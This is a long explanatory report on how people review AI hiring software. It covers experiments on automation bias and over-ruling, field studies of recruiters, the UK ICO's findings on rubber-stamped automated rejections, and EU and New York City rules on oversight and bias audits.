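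Gaudeul and colleagues conclude from the interviews and the equal reliance on the two AIs that reviewers go along with discriminatory software when it serves the organisation's aims. The experiment did not test this conclusion, because participants had no employer telling them what to prioritise. They stood to earn more with the generic AI than with the fair one, but did not follow it more often. However, a professional who ignores a small bonus in a survey might still comply with a manager who expects the software to be right.

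Interviewees also wanted to know when to override a recommendation. They thought they were better than AI at judging personal qualities and unusual circumstances, and doubted that software could score an interview. They wanted feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. Without that feedback, a reviewer cannot learn when to trust the software.

The researchers recommend that organisations require reasons for overrides, record them and check the final decisions for bias. Testing the software alone would miss any bias that staff add. The JRC's fair AI would have passed a test for the direct use of nationality, but German professionals who used it still favoured German applicants.

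### Close following in one experiment, weak following in the other

In the University of Washington's résumé experiment, a severely biased AI shifted participants' choices by about 41 percentage points in high-status jobs. In the JRC experiment, a two-step difference in grades shifted them by about 5. The two measures are not equivalent, but such a large gap is unlikely to be a matter of measurement alone. Several differences in design could explain it:

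- **The candidates.** The Washington participants chose between candidates with similar qualifications, so the recommendation was one of the few things that set them apart. The JRC applicants could also differ in education, income, age and interview score, which gave participants other grounds for a choice.
- **The advice.** A tick or a cross is simple to follow. The JRC's grades showed how the AI had assessed each characteristic, and a participant who thought income irrelevant to doing sums could see a reason to disagree.
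- **The reading.** The Washington participants had four minutes for five résumés, and following the AI saved them effort. The JRC participants could compare two short columns in a few seconds.
- **Their own criteria.** The JRC participants stated their preferences before they started and then saw them set out in a table. This may have encouraged them to apply their own criteria instead of the AI's.

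The warning about the generic AI probably matters less, because participants gave no more weight to the fair AI. Money does not explain the difference either. The JRC participants, unlike those in Washington, earned more for good choices, which should have made them follow the AI more closely. Professional experience could have made the JRC participants more confident in their own judgement, although hiring experience made almost no difference in Washington.

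Neither team varied these features one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown. The similarity of the candidates and the simplicity of the advice seem the most likely causes. If so, reviewers will follow software most closely when it ranks applicants who look similar on paper, which is common when a job attracts hundreds of qualified people.

Review failed to remove the bias in both experiments, but in different ways. In the Washington experiment, most of the bias reached the shortlist. In the JRC experiment, participants weakened the software's bias by ignoring most of its advice, and added some bias of their own. Suppose an AI recommends the man in 80 of 100 pairs of a man and a woman, and reviewers follow it 55% of the time regardless of whom it recommends. They will choose the man in 53 pairs. Their choices are much less biased than the AI's, but only because they rejected good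 and bad advice alike. Tossing a coin would be slightly less biased still, since it would select the man in about 50 pairs.

The JRC participants exercised independent judgement, but it led them to worse choices than the AI's. Frequent disagreement with the software is therefore no better a sign of effective review than frequent agreement.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, classifies software for recruiting and selecting job applicants as high-risk. Article 14 requires the companies that develop high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including the right not to be discriminated against.

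The people who oversee a system must be able to understand its capabilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. The article names this bias but does not mention algorithm aversion.

The JRC experiment gave participants much of what Article 14 describes. They saw how the AI had graded each characteristic, knew whether it used gender and nationality, and could ignore its advice. Biased advice still influenced them, and they made poor use of accurate advice. An employer could therefore buy software that satisfies the design requirements and still get biased decisions from the people who oversee it.

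Compliance may also be difficult to judge. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) notes that oversight under Article 14 covers fundamental rights as well as accuracy, and raises the question of whether an employer's reviewer has to accept the software developer's definition of fairness. The developer might think it fair to leave gender out of the inputs, while the employer wants men and women to advance at similar rates. Without an agreed correct outcome, it is hard to prove that automation bias distorted a decision, and the paper concludes that expert testimony is the only workable form of proof for now. Drawing on the JRC's design, an employer could also have some of its reviewers judge a sample of applications without seeing the scores, then compare their choices with those of colleagues who did see them.

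These requirements do not yet apply to hiring tools. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for hiring software and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. In the meantime, job applicants in the EU can rely on discrimination law and on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing.

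## Field studies of recruiters who follow or overrule a score

The professionals in the European Commission's experiment gave the AI's grades little weight, but they were judging volunteers on short tasks, so real hiring may differ. In one study of 15 firms, managers who often overruled a job test hired people who left sooner. In another study, working recruiters who received fairly accurate recommendations would have done better to accept all of them. Recruiters got better results in two recent experiments where software gave them new information about applicants and left the choice to them.

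### Why wrongful rejections are hard to measure

An employer can only guess at its wrongful rejections, because the people it rejects never do the job.

This also makes it hard to judge whether a score is any good. Suppose 100 applicants get low scores, and a manager hires 10 of them, eight of whom do well. The score looks useless, but the manager may have picked the 10 who impressed her most in an interview. The other 90 may have been much weaker or just as good, and the employer's records would look the same either way.

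Software that learns from these records has the same problem, because the records show performance only for people who were chosen. Some recruitment software learns instead from behaviour such as clicks and applications. Zhao and Wei (2026) point out in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* that such data don't separate whether a person was qualified from whether anyone saw or liked the profile.

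An employer could measure wrongful rejections by advancing a random sample of the applicants it was about to reject. If it was about to reject 800 people and 10% of those decisions were wrong, a random 50 would include about five good candidates. The employer would also have to interview about 45 unsuitable people. Without such a sample, researchers need substitutes, such as applicants whom a manager first passed over and later hired.

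### Managers who overruled a job test

In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for applicants to the same kind of low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call centre work. The test covered technical skills, personality, cognitive skills and reactions to situations at work. An algorithm turned the answers into a green, yellow or red score. The firms encouraged hiring managers to consider the score but let them hire whomever they preferred.

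The researchers judged hires mainly by how long they stayed. Turnover was expensive for these firms because new workers spent their first weeks in paid training, and half of those who left did so within 99 days. In the final working paper (2017), Hoffman and colleagues estimate that people hired after the test was introduced stayed about 25% longer than people hired without it. The test therefore contained useful information, and managers made at least some use of it.

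The managers also overruled the score often. The researchers counted an exception for each pair of applicants in the same pool where the manager hired the lower-rated one and not the higher-rated one, with green ranked above yellow and yellow above red. They then divided the number of exceptions by the largest number possible in that pool. For example, if a manager fills five jobs from 10 green and 10 yellow applicants, hiring only yellow applicants would create 50 exceptions (5 × 10), the maximum. Hiring four green applicants and one yellow one would leave six green applicants without a job, creating six exceptions and a rate of 12%. The average rate across nearly 3,700 pools was 22%.

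Managers who made many more exceptions than others at the same location, choosing from similar applicant pools, hired people who left sooner. An exception rate one standard deviation higher (about 10 percentage points) was associated with 6% shorter stays. The researchers estimated that workers would stay about 15% longer at a firm whose managers rarely made exceptions (the 10th percentile) than at one whose managers often did (the 90th).

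### Whether the managers knew something the test did not

Hoffman and colleagues found that the managers who overruled the test most often had hires who left sooner. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew better, those who made the most exceptions would have had the longest-staying hires. The researchers concluded that managers often made exceptions because they were biased or mistaken. Managers may still have learned useful things in interviews that the questionnaire missed, but not enough to make up for their mistakes.

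A manager might also make exceptions because the green applicants in a particular month are unusually weak. To check this, the researchers compared yellow applicants hired as exceptions with green applicants from the same pool whom the manager passed over that month but who got a job there later. If the manager had chosen well, the yellow applicants should have stayed longer. The green applicants stayed 4% longer, but this estimate is too imprecise to show a real difference. The results were clearer for red applicants hired as exceptions. The green applicants passed over for them stayed about 14% longer, and the yellow applicants about 12% longer.

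This comparison comes close to measuring wrongful rejections, but it covers only applicants who were still available later and were then hired. Those the firm never hired may have been weaker.

The researchers also had no records of job offers, so some apparent exceptions may be cases in which every green applicant turned the job down. The results held in pools with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this is less likely. The researchers also checked whether managers were accepting shorter stays in exchange for faster workers. Among about 62,000 workers with output records, those hired by managers who made many exceptions were no more productive.

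Nobody randomly assigned managers more or less freedom to make exceptions, so the study is better evidence for checking how each manager's exceptions turn out than for banning exceptions. The setting also favoured the test, because the job consisted of one repetitive task. The managers generally did not supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes. Hoffman and colleagues caution that a manager's judgement may be worth more in skilled jobs with complex tasks.

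### Why a better AI can lead to less effort

A recruiter can also do harm by checking too little. Dell'Acqua argues in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* that this becomes more likely as software improves, even if the recruiter is perfectly rational.

In his model, a candidate is either good or not. The recruiter gets 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one. She can either examine the application carefully, which always reveals the right answer but takes effort C, or skip this and go with the AI.

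Carefully examining a candidate is therefore worth 1 − C, while following the AI is worth the probability that it is right. She examines a candidate only if, after seeing the AI's assessment, she puts the probability that the candidate is good between C and 1 − C. If C is 0.1, she doesn't examine a candidate when the AI makes her more than 90% sure that the candidate is good or more than 90% sure that the candidate is not.

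The AI gives each candidate a signal s between 0 and 1. Its precision is a, where 1 means that the signal is useless and higher numbers mean that it is more informative. If half of all candidates are good, the probability that a candidate with signal s is good is:

s^(a−1) / (s^(a−1) + (1 − s)^(a−1))

If a is 2, a candidate with a signal of 0.8 has an 80% probability of being someone who should advance, so the recruiter examines the application and decides correctly. If a is 3, the same signal means a probability of 94%, so she accepts the candidate without checking, and about 6 in 100 such candidates are wrongly advanced. Her choice is sensible because checking would take 0.1 in effort to avoid a 6% risk of losing 1. Her employer may disagree if a bad hire harms it much more than it harms her.

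In this model, decisions are perfect when the AI is perfect, or when it is useless and the recruiter therefore checks everyone. They are less accurate in between, so improving a weak AI can make the final decisions worse.

The argument depends on the assumption that effort always reveals the right answer. Dell'Acqua makes this assumption to simplify the mathematics and argues that the basic conflict remains without it. But if careful recruiters also make mistakes, more effort can lead them to overrule an AI that was right, a possibility the model excludes.

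### What recruiters did with better and worse AI

To test the model, Dell'Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters to judge 44 applications each for a software job. They had to choose interviewees based only on mathematical ability. He built the applications from an OECD survey of adult skills that includes a maths test, so he knew the right answer for every candidate, including those the recruiters rejected. The recruiters earned their usual hourly rate and a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

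He randomly gave each recruiter either no AI or one of three versions, which were right about 75%, about 85% or more than 99% of the time. Recruiters with an AI were told how accurate it was. The first 12 applications were for practice. The table covers the other 32, for the 162 recruiters who passed an attention check. For each AI, it shows the average of the group without AI plus that AI's estimated effect.

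| AI accuracy | Recommendations followed | Correct decisions | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72.3% | 20 |
| About 75% | 53% | 75.4% | 30 |
| About 85% | 74% | 74.4% | 19 |
| Over 99% | 85% | 84.8% | 19 |

Recruiters with the 75% AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% AI, a clear difference, but they did not click on significantly more sections. Recruiters with the 85% AI took about as long as those with no AI, which suggests that the worse AI slowed people down, not that the better AI noticeably reduced their effort.

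The evidence that the better AI led to worse decisions is weak. The difference between 75.4% and 74.4% could easily be chance (p = 0.52). Dell'Acqua's claim is based on a second measure, a 10-point score that also accounts for recruiters' confidence in each decision. On that score, recruiters with the 75% AI did better by about 0.2 points, a borderline result (p = 0.06).

In Dell'Acqua's results, recruiters with high-quality AI did slightly better than recruiters with no AI, though the difference was not significant. *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) quotes a passage from Ethan Mollick's popular book *Co-Intelligence* in which Mollick claims that the recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with none.

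Recruiters with the 85%-accurate AI were right 74% of the time, so they would have made far fewer mistakes by accepting every recommendation. Recruiters with the 75%-accurate AI took much longer and were about as accurate as their AI. Even recruiters who knew that their AI was almost always right rejected about 15% of its recommendations. Nearly all of these rejections introduced new errors, so their spoil rate was about 15%.

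Collins asks in a subtitle whether it is better when the human is asleep at the wheel. In this experiment, it was better for accuracy. An employer with these recruiters should choose the 85% AI and limit how often they overrule it, rather than buy a worse one to keep them alert. But the experiment gave the recruiters little chance to show what they could add. They saw only a few facts about each person, from the same survey that engineers had used to develop the algorithms, and could not interview anyone.

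Experience did not solve the problem. The near-perfect AI raised accuracy by 11 percentage points among recruiters with considerable HR experience and by 17 among the others. Dell'Acqua attributes the smaller gain to experienced recruiters being more likely to think for themselves, which helps only when the software makes errors they can correct.

### Human decisions after an AI interview

Software can also collect information without recommending anyone. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested this with about 70,000 applicants for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. Working with PSG Global Solutions, a company that recruits for other firms, they randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Every applicant also took a test of language and analytical skills. A human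 recruiter then reviewed the interview and the test and decided whether to offer a job.

Recruiters offered jobs to 9.73% of applicants after AI interviews and 8.70% after human ones, a 12% increase. Applicants in the AI group were also 18% more likely to start a job and 17% more likely to stay in it for at least a month. The firm's recruiters had predicted that the AI would do worse on both offers and retention.

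The additional offers do not appear to reflect lower standards. Among applicants who accepted an offer, those the AI had interviewed were 6% more likely to start and 6% more likely to still be there a month later. In their September 2026 revision of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel also report no decline in the productivity of the people hired.

The random assignment allows an indirect estimate of wrongful rejections, because the two groups should have contained about the same number of suitable people. Per 10,000 applicants, recruiters made 973 offers after AI interviews and 870 after human ones. The additional hires don't seem to have been worse, so for every 10,000 applicants interviewed by humans, recruiters probably rejected roughly 100 suitable people they would have accepted after AI interviews. The data don't show who these people were, and staying for a month is a low standard of suitability.

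It is less clear why the AI interviews led to better results. They covered more of the required topics, and recruiters gave more of these applicants medium scores instead of low ones. Recruiters also relied less on the interview score and more on the language test than they did after their own interviews. However, in the human group, recruiters reviewed only their own interviews, while in the AI group they reviewed interviews they had taken no part in. Some of the benefit might therefore come from separating the interviewer from the decision-maker, which could be done without AI.

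About 5% of applicants ended the interview because they did not want to talk to an AI, and 7% of AI interviews had technical problems. According to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, recruiters took about twice as long to review AI interviews as human ones. Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory position at PSG after the study ended.

### Recruiters who saw a report on the interview

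Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, measured what an AI's ratings of an applicant's skills add to a résumé. Their first experiment used 1,108 applicants for four technical jobs, all of whom had completed an AI interview. Some recruiters made shortlists using each applicant's résumé and an automated résumé score. Others also saw a report in which the AI rated the applicant's skills. A hiring manager then interviewed everyone shortlisted without knowing which recruiters had chosen them.

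Candidates chosen with the report passed this final interview 46% of the time, compared with 29% of the others. The true difference could be anywhere from about 1 to 34 percentage points. A second experiment, with 34,493 applicants for a junior developer job, found a difference of 20 points, but it was not statistically significant at the 5% level. Passing an interview is also another person's judgement, not a measure of job performance. Two of the four authors are affiliated with micro1, which developed the interview software.

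Each report linked to the video and full transcript of the interview, but recruiters typically did not open them, so their results did not come from checking the AI's work. They would probably have missed an error in the report, although such errors may have been rare. An independent expert who watched 60 of the interviews agreed with the AI on 96% of its judgements about whether a candidate had shown any ability in a given skill.

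Aka and colleagues also followed unsuccessful applicants, which few hiring studies do. Five months after the second experiment, they checked LinkedIn for new jobs. Among applicants invited to the AI interview, 41% of those whom recruiters shortlisted had reported a new job, compared with 23% of those who passed the AI interview, 21% of those who failed it and 16% of those who never completed it. The small gap between those who passed and those who failed could mean that the AI's pass mark is a poor predictor of who is employable. But finding a job also depends on how hard a person looks, and it does not show how well they would have done in the job they didn't get.

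About 75% of the applicants invited to the AI interview never completed it. Some may have been strong candidates, but even a perfect count of wrongful rejections would leave them out because nobody rejected them. Aka and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Avery and others in which applicants were about 53% less likely to continue when they had to record an interview scored by AI. The drop was largest among women and the most qualified applicants.

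## What the UK regulator found when employers said a person decides

Recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment had to judge every application, but a hiring manager at work can reject an applicant without opening the application, and the records will still show that a person decided. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, examined this problem in *Recruitment rewired*, released on 31 March 2026. Most of the employers it spoke to called their software decision support, meaning that people made the decisions with the software's help. The ICO concluded that many of them were probably relying on solely automated decisions for part of the hiring process.

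### The employers and the evidence

In 2024, before turning to employers, the ICO audited several developers and providers of AI recruitment tools, with their consent. *Recruiting the right AI*, by the law firm Doyle Clayton, reports that the audits produced 296 recommendations, most often about how the companies managed privacy, followed by how they assessed risks. ITPro's *AI recruitment tools are still a privacy nightmare* reports that the developers accepted all of them at least in part. Fairness and accuracy were among the main themes, but the number of recommendations does not measure how often the tools were wrong. The ICO also noted that many providers did not design or market their scores for making decisions, but employers could still use them that way, so it had to ask employers whether they did.

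For its 2026 report, the ICO looked for employers likely to use automated hiring tools by searching the web, including case studies on the sites of more than ten software suppliers. It then checked the employers' privacy notices and careers pages for signs of automated decisions. Between March 2025 and January 2026 it gathered evidence from 37 employers, 16 in video meetings and 21 by correspondence. Some demonstrated their software, and the ICO also received privacy notices and risk assessments. The report's *Introduction* describes this voluntary exercise as neither an audit nor an investigation.

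The ICO judged that 16 of the 37 employers (43%) were likely to be making solely automated decisions about candidates. It had selected the sample partly for signs of automation, so this percentage is not an estimate for UK employers in general. Parts of the report go further than this finding and describe employers in general as using the tools to make solely automated decisions. However, the employers had a reason to emphasise human review, because they were describing their own practices to a regulator.

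The report gives evidence about how employers reached decisions, but it names no employers or tools. It does not cover what happened to candidates, so it cannot show how many suitable people the employers rejected.

Surveys differ widely on how common automated decisions are. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment of the costs and benefits of new guidance, cites a government survey in which 1% of UK businesses handling digital personal data reported automated decision-making in 2024. Among large businesses, 10% did. *Recruitment rewired* cites a survey of 1,000 UK recruitment and HR professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% reported automating rejections entirely. The two surveys covered different groups and activities, but the gap may also depend on what respondents count as automated.

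According to the draft assessment, the official figure is low because many systems still involve people. The findings on recruitment weaken that explanation, because a survey that relies on employers' descriptions will undercount automated decisions if employers overestimate their own involvement. The assessment also reports that 84% of organisations using AI say they check its outputs, but an employer that reads only its highest-scoring applications could truthfully say this too.

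### The test of meaningful human involvement

Article 22A of the UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law, applies to decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect on a person. The ICO considers recruitment decisions likely to qualify. A decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it.

The ICO treats a decision as human only if a person has real influence over it before it takes effect, and the authority and competence to change it. Someone who applies the software's result without considering whether it is right does not meet this standard, even if they click the "reject" button themselves. Reviewing a rejection afterwards does not make the original decision human either, although the employer may have to offer a review as a remedy.

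The power to overrule the software is also not enough if the manager doesn't consider using it. In the ICO's example of a process that passes, a recruiter goes through every candidate's score, profile and answers, weighs the software's recommendation against other information such as the CV, and decides whether to advance or reject each person.

Hiring managers and psychologists often help set up the software, for instance by deciding how much weight to give adaptability. The ICO does not count this as involvement in the later decisions, because it happens long before anyone applies and cannot change a particular outcome. Suppose transcription software garbles a candidate's answer and the screening software gives the garbled text a low score. The manager who chose the weights never sees the transcript, so her earlier work cannot correct the mistake.

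Choosing the weights affects far more candidates than reviewing any single application, which is a good reason to hold the employer responsible for the weights. But the same weights apply to everyone, so the employer can't tell from them whether the software has misread one person.

The legal test is whether a person influences a decision, and it does not require the decision to improve. The professionals in the European Commission's experiment could ignore the AI and often did, but they chose no better than colleagues who worked without it. An employer could meet the test with reviewers like these and still have no evidence that review had reduced its errors.

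### Why errors among red candidates survive

In the ICO's red, amber and green case study, the manager reads the green applications and perhaps some amber ones, but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO concludes that the manager rubber-stamped the red rejections, which makes those decisions solely automated, even though the manager was trained to review every score and could see everyone's answers.

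A single hiring round can therefore contain both kinds of decision. A manager gives one candidate's answers full attention, while another candidate is rejected on a low score alone. The ICO does not report how often managers in its sample opened low-scoring applications.

Applying the formula for the final error to each colour separately shows the consequences. All the numbers below are invented. The software advances green candidates and rejects the others unless the manager intervenes. When the manager reads an application properly, the catch rate is 80% and the spoil rate is 2%. When the manager only glances at a red application, the catch rate is 4% and the spoil rate is zero.

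| Band | Candidates | Software's errors | What the manager does | Errors left | Errors added | Final errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 200 | 50 | Reads all | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| Amber | 300 | 100 | Reads half | 60 | 2 | 62 |
| Red | 500 | 50 | Glances at all | 48 | 0 | 48 |
| Total | 1,000 | 200 | – | 118 | 5 | 123 |

The manager's work reduces the overall error rate from 20% to 12.3%. The rate falls from 25% to 6.5% in the green band, but only from 10% to 9.6% in the red band. Of the 50 suitable candidates whom the software marked red, 48 are still rejected.

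The employer is unlikely to notice. It interviews the green candidates, so it sees that the manager's shortlist is much better than the software's. If it also records a glance as a review, its files will show that a person checked all 500 red candidates.

The manager's priorities are understandable, but they don't help the suitable candidates in the red band. At five minutes each, reading the red applications properly would take about 42 hours and find 38 more suitable people than glancing at them would. Reading the other 150 amber applications would take 12.5 hours and find 40. A manager with limited time should therefore finish the amber applications first, and one with only a few posts to fill may stop long before finishing them.

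The case for reading red applications also depends on how accurate the software is. If only 10 of the 500 red candidates were suitable, reading all 500 applications properly would rescue 8 of them but wrongly advance about 10 others, so total errors would rise slightly. But a later interview can screen out a candidate who was wrongly advanced, while a rejected candidate usually gets no further chance, so counting the two errors equally understates the value of reading the red applications.

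Reading the applications may not be enough if the reviewer can see the colours. In the University of Washington experiment, participants who had the résumés in front of them still largely followed the ticks and crosses. An employer would get a less biased estimate of how many suitable people the software rejects if someone good at recognising them read a random sample of red applications without seeing the colours.

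### The law before and after 5 February 2026

Until 5 February 2026, Article 22 of the UK GDPR prohibited solely automated decisions with significant effects unless the decision was necessary for a contract, the law required or authorised it, or the person gave explicit consent. Employers also had to offer safeguards, at least the right to obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

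The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced this article with Articles 22A to 22D. Employers can now make solely automated decisions on almost any of the usual legal grounds for using personal data, as long as they provide the safeguards. These grounds include "legitimate interests", which lets an organisation use data for its own purposes unless the interests of the people concerned outweigh those purposes. Stricter rules remain for special category data, such as information about health or ethnicity, which employers can use to make automated decisions only if they also meet one of the conditions in Article 22B.

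The ICO did most of its work with employers while the old rules were in force, so it focused on requirements that are largely the same under the old and new rules. The new article puts the phrase "meaningful human involvement" into the law, but the ICO's guidance had already ruled out token review.

The old rules gave employers a strong reason to describe their software as decision support. An employer that admitted to automated rejections needed an exception, most obviously contract or consent. The ICO found that many employers relied on one or both as their general legal ground for using applicants' data, and it considers both unlikely to be appropriate in most recruitment. An employer that admitted to automated rejections might therefore have struggled to justify them. Automated rejections are easier to justify under the new rules, so employers have less to lose by describing the process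 accurately.

### What employers owe candidates when nobody is meaningfully involved

Article 22C sets out four safeguards: information about the decision, a chance to make representations, human intervention and a way to contest the outcome.

The ICO's *Transparency and safeguards* explains that a general privacy notice at the start of an application does not satisfy the duty to inform candidates about the decision itself. Many employers seemed to treat the notice as enough. The ICO also found little evidence that employers meaningfully explained the software's logic, and it did not see them telling candidates how accurate the tools were.

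The regulator's case studies show how a process can look compliant and still fail. One employer's privacy policy listed candidates' rights in full but stated only that screening "may be automated". Another employer, which used games to assess behaviour, had an online form for requesting human review but never pointed candidates to the policy that linked to it. A third used a chatbot to interview candidates and told them in follow-up emails that they could ask for human intervention, but it had no procedure for handling those requests.

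The ICO's findings on ordinary complaints procedures are not entirely consistent. According to its summary, many employers had standard ways to contest a decision and involve a person. But the detailed chapter identifies only two that offered human review of a decision, and they did so as a general dispute procedure, not as a legal right. The ICO found no widespread evidence that candidates could use the safeguards.

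Employers nearly always reported that rejected candidates rarely questioned a decision. The ICO says it cannot tell why from its evidence. Candidates may accept the result, want to move on to other applications, or be unaware that software rejected them. A low number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that the rejections were right.

When an employer wrongly believes that a person is involved in its hiring decisions, nobody properly considers a low-scoring application or tells the candidate that she can ask for a person to consider it.

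Even a working right to review would leave most errors in place if few people used it. In the invented example, suppose that 10 of the rejected red candidates ask for a review. If they are no more likely than the others to be suitable, about one of them will have been wrongly rejected, and the other 47 wrongful rejections will go unexamined. Better information could help suitable candidates recognise a mistake, but they would still have to judge their own applications without seeing anyone else's. Employers therefore need to test their rejections themselves rather than rely on complaints.

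### The employers' case for automation

Employers use these tools mainly for speed and consistency. Large employers cannot easily read every application, and they are receiving more as candidates use generative AI to write them. Employers told the ICO that automation shortened hiring and improved retention, and that the candidates who reached the final stages were more engaged and performed better. These are self-reports without a comparison group, but the retention claim has some outside support. In Hoffman and colleagues' study of 15 firms, people hired with a job test stayed longer than people hired without one.

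Employers can also reasonably argue that partial human review makes hiring less consistent. If a manager opens half of the amber applications, two candidates with identical answers can get different results because of their places in the list. A fixed cut-off would at least give both candidates the same result.

Employers can claim consistency as a benefit only if the software gives the same answers the same score. *Humanless Resources*, a July 2026 investigation by the campaign group Privacy International, tested two AI recruitment platforms and found that the same algorithm scored identical CVs differently across attempts. Generic CVs written by AI left out obvious information but still scored higher than those written by people. Two platforms are a small sample, but the result shows that employers should test for consistency before claiming it.

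The ICO accepts much of the employers' case. It acknowledges that the tools exist to reduce human labour and that this necessarily reduces human involvement. In *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026), it tells applicants that an employer may reject them for scoring below a threshold before a recruiter can look at their application, and that automated decisions can be lawful. The same page cites an Institute of Student Employers survey in which 70% of employers expected to use more AI and automation in recruitment over the next five years.

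The regulator says employers must either ensure meaningful human involvement in each decision about each candidate, or be open about automating decisions and provide the required safeguards. If people review only the promising applications, employers cannot describe the whole process as human.

This is a fair answer to the legal question, and open automation will often be more realistic for a large employer. The ICO asks for consistent human involvement within each hiring stage, which appears to allow employers to combine automation with human review. An employer could use an openly automated cut-off as one stage, with safeguards for everyone below it, and then have a manager read every remaining application.

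Being open about automation does not improve a bad score, so the ICO also expects employers to test for bias regularly. The ICO's *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026) suggests that employers consider monthly reviews and ask developers about their own testing. A few employers in the sample already reviewed outcomes regularly, but many had not fully assessed whether their processes were fair. Such reviews can show that one group is advancing less often than another, but they will not identify a suitable candidate whom the software rejected for a reason unrelated to any group.

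### Guidance and enforcement up to December 2026

The ICO published draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), together with its findings. The guidance covers how to decide whether a process is solely automated and how to provide each safeguard. The consultation closed on 29 May. At that point, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*, the ICO expected to release the final version in the summer, followed by a statutory code of practice. Courts will have to take the code into account in relevant cases, but it is unlikely to take effect before 2027.

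The final guidance seems to be late. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising dated 13 November 2026, still refers to "forthcoming AI and ADM [automated decision-making] guidance products", which could include the code as well as the guidance. On 9 November, Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) also described the code as forthcoming.

All 16 employers that the ICO identified agreed to act on its recommendations. The ICO's *Next steps* says the regulator gave them a deadline for the improvements. The ICO has also asked them for further information to show what they have done. Their agreement is weaker evidence of change than a check on whether managers now open low-scoring applications.

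Technology's Legal Edge interpreted the report as a strong signal that enforcement may follow. As of early December 2026, however, the regulator does not appear to have taken public enforcement action against any employer over automated hiring. It can impose fines of up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Its powers passed to a new body, the Information Commission, on 30 September 2026. *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026), an announcement from the government's culture department (DCMS), describes this as a change of governance that leaves the existing powers in place.

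Candidates may also find it hard to get the regulator to act on a complaint. Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026) reported in June that critics had accused the regulator of ignoring thousands of data protection complaints and were threatening legal action. These complaints were about data protection in general, but a rejected applicant whose employer refuses a review would have to complain through the same system.

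Regulators in the EU, where the older restrictions on automated decisions still apply, are examining the same claim. Mondaq's *AEPD Warns On Use Of AI In Recruitment* describes a warning from Spain's data protection authority to a company that planned to score and rank CVs. The company called the software a support tool and promised that a person would always make the final decision. The authority replied that this person must be able to assess the score critically and reach their own conclusion. The warning was preventive and carried no penalty.

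The European Data Protection Board has chosen automated decisions in recruitment as the subject of its 2027 joint enforcement action, according to *Automated Recruitment*, a blog post by Privacy Track, which sells privacy software. The board brings together the EU's national regulators, so the action will not cover the UK. But it could produce evidence that the ICO's voluntary review could not, if the regulators examine how long reviewers spend on rejected applications and how often they change the result.

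## New York City's bias audits and the audit of their enforcement

The UK regulator examined who makes hiring decisions but did not measure the results. New York City's Local Law 144 instead requires employers that use certain hiring software to have an independent auditor compare the rates at which the software selects men and women, and people of different races. Few employers have published such an audit, partly because the law lets them decide whether it covers their software. The audits also usually leave out managers' later choices, so they can't show whether human review reduced the software's bias or added to it.

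### What the law requires

The city enacted the law in 2021, and its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. The department's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the detailed requirements. An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. An auditor who helped develop the tool, or who has a financial interest in the employer or vendor, does not count as independent.

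The employer must publish a summary of the results on its website, including the number of applicants and the selection rate for each group. It must also notify candidates who live in the city at least 10 business days before it uses the tool.

The notice must explain how to request a different selection process, if one is available. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes this as a right to "opt out", but the rules do not require employers to offer an alternative. Even a candidate who can choose a human reviewer cannot know whether that would be fairer, because employers do not have to publish figures on their reviewers' bias.

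The law sets no limit on how biased a tool may be. An employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

### How an employer can place itself outside the law

Local Law 144 covers software that employers use "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The department's rules limit this to cases where the employer relies on the software's output "with no other factors considered", gives the output more weight "than any other criterion in the set", or uses it "to overrule conclusions derived from other factors including human decision-making".

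An employer might tell its managers to give equal weight to a candidate's score, CV and written answers, and never to let the score overrule their conclusions. None of the three descriptions fits this use of the score, so the employer does not need an audit or have to notify candidates. A competitor that uses the same software to reject everyone below a fixed score has to comply in full.

The definition does not explain how to measure weight. For example, an employer could rate candidates out of 100 on three criteria, giving the software's score a weight of 30% and the CV and written answers 35% each. If the software's scores range from 20 to 90 but managers rate almost every CV and answer between 70 and 80, the software's score can change a candidate's total by up to 21 points (0.3 × 70), while the CV and the answers can change it by only 3.5 points each (0.35 × 10). The software then largely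 determines the ranking despite having the lowest official weight.

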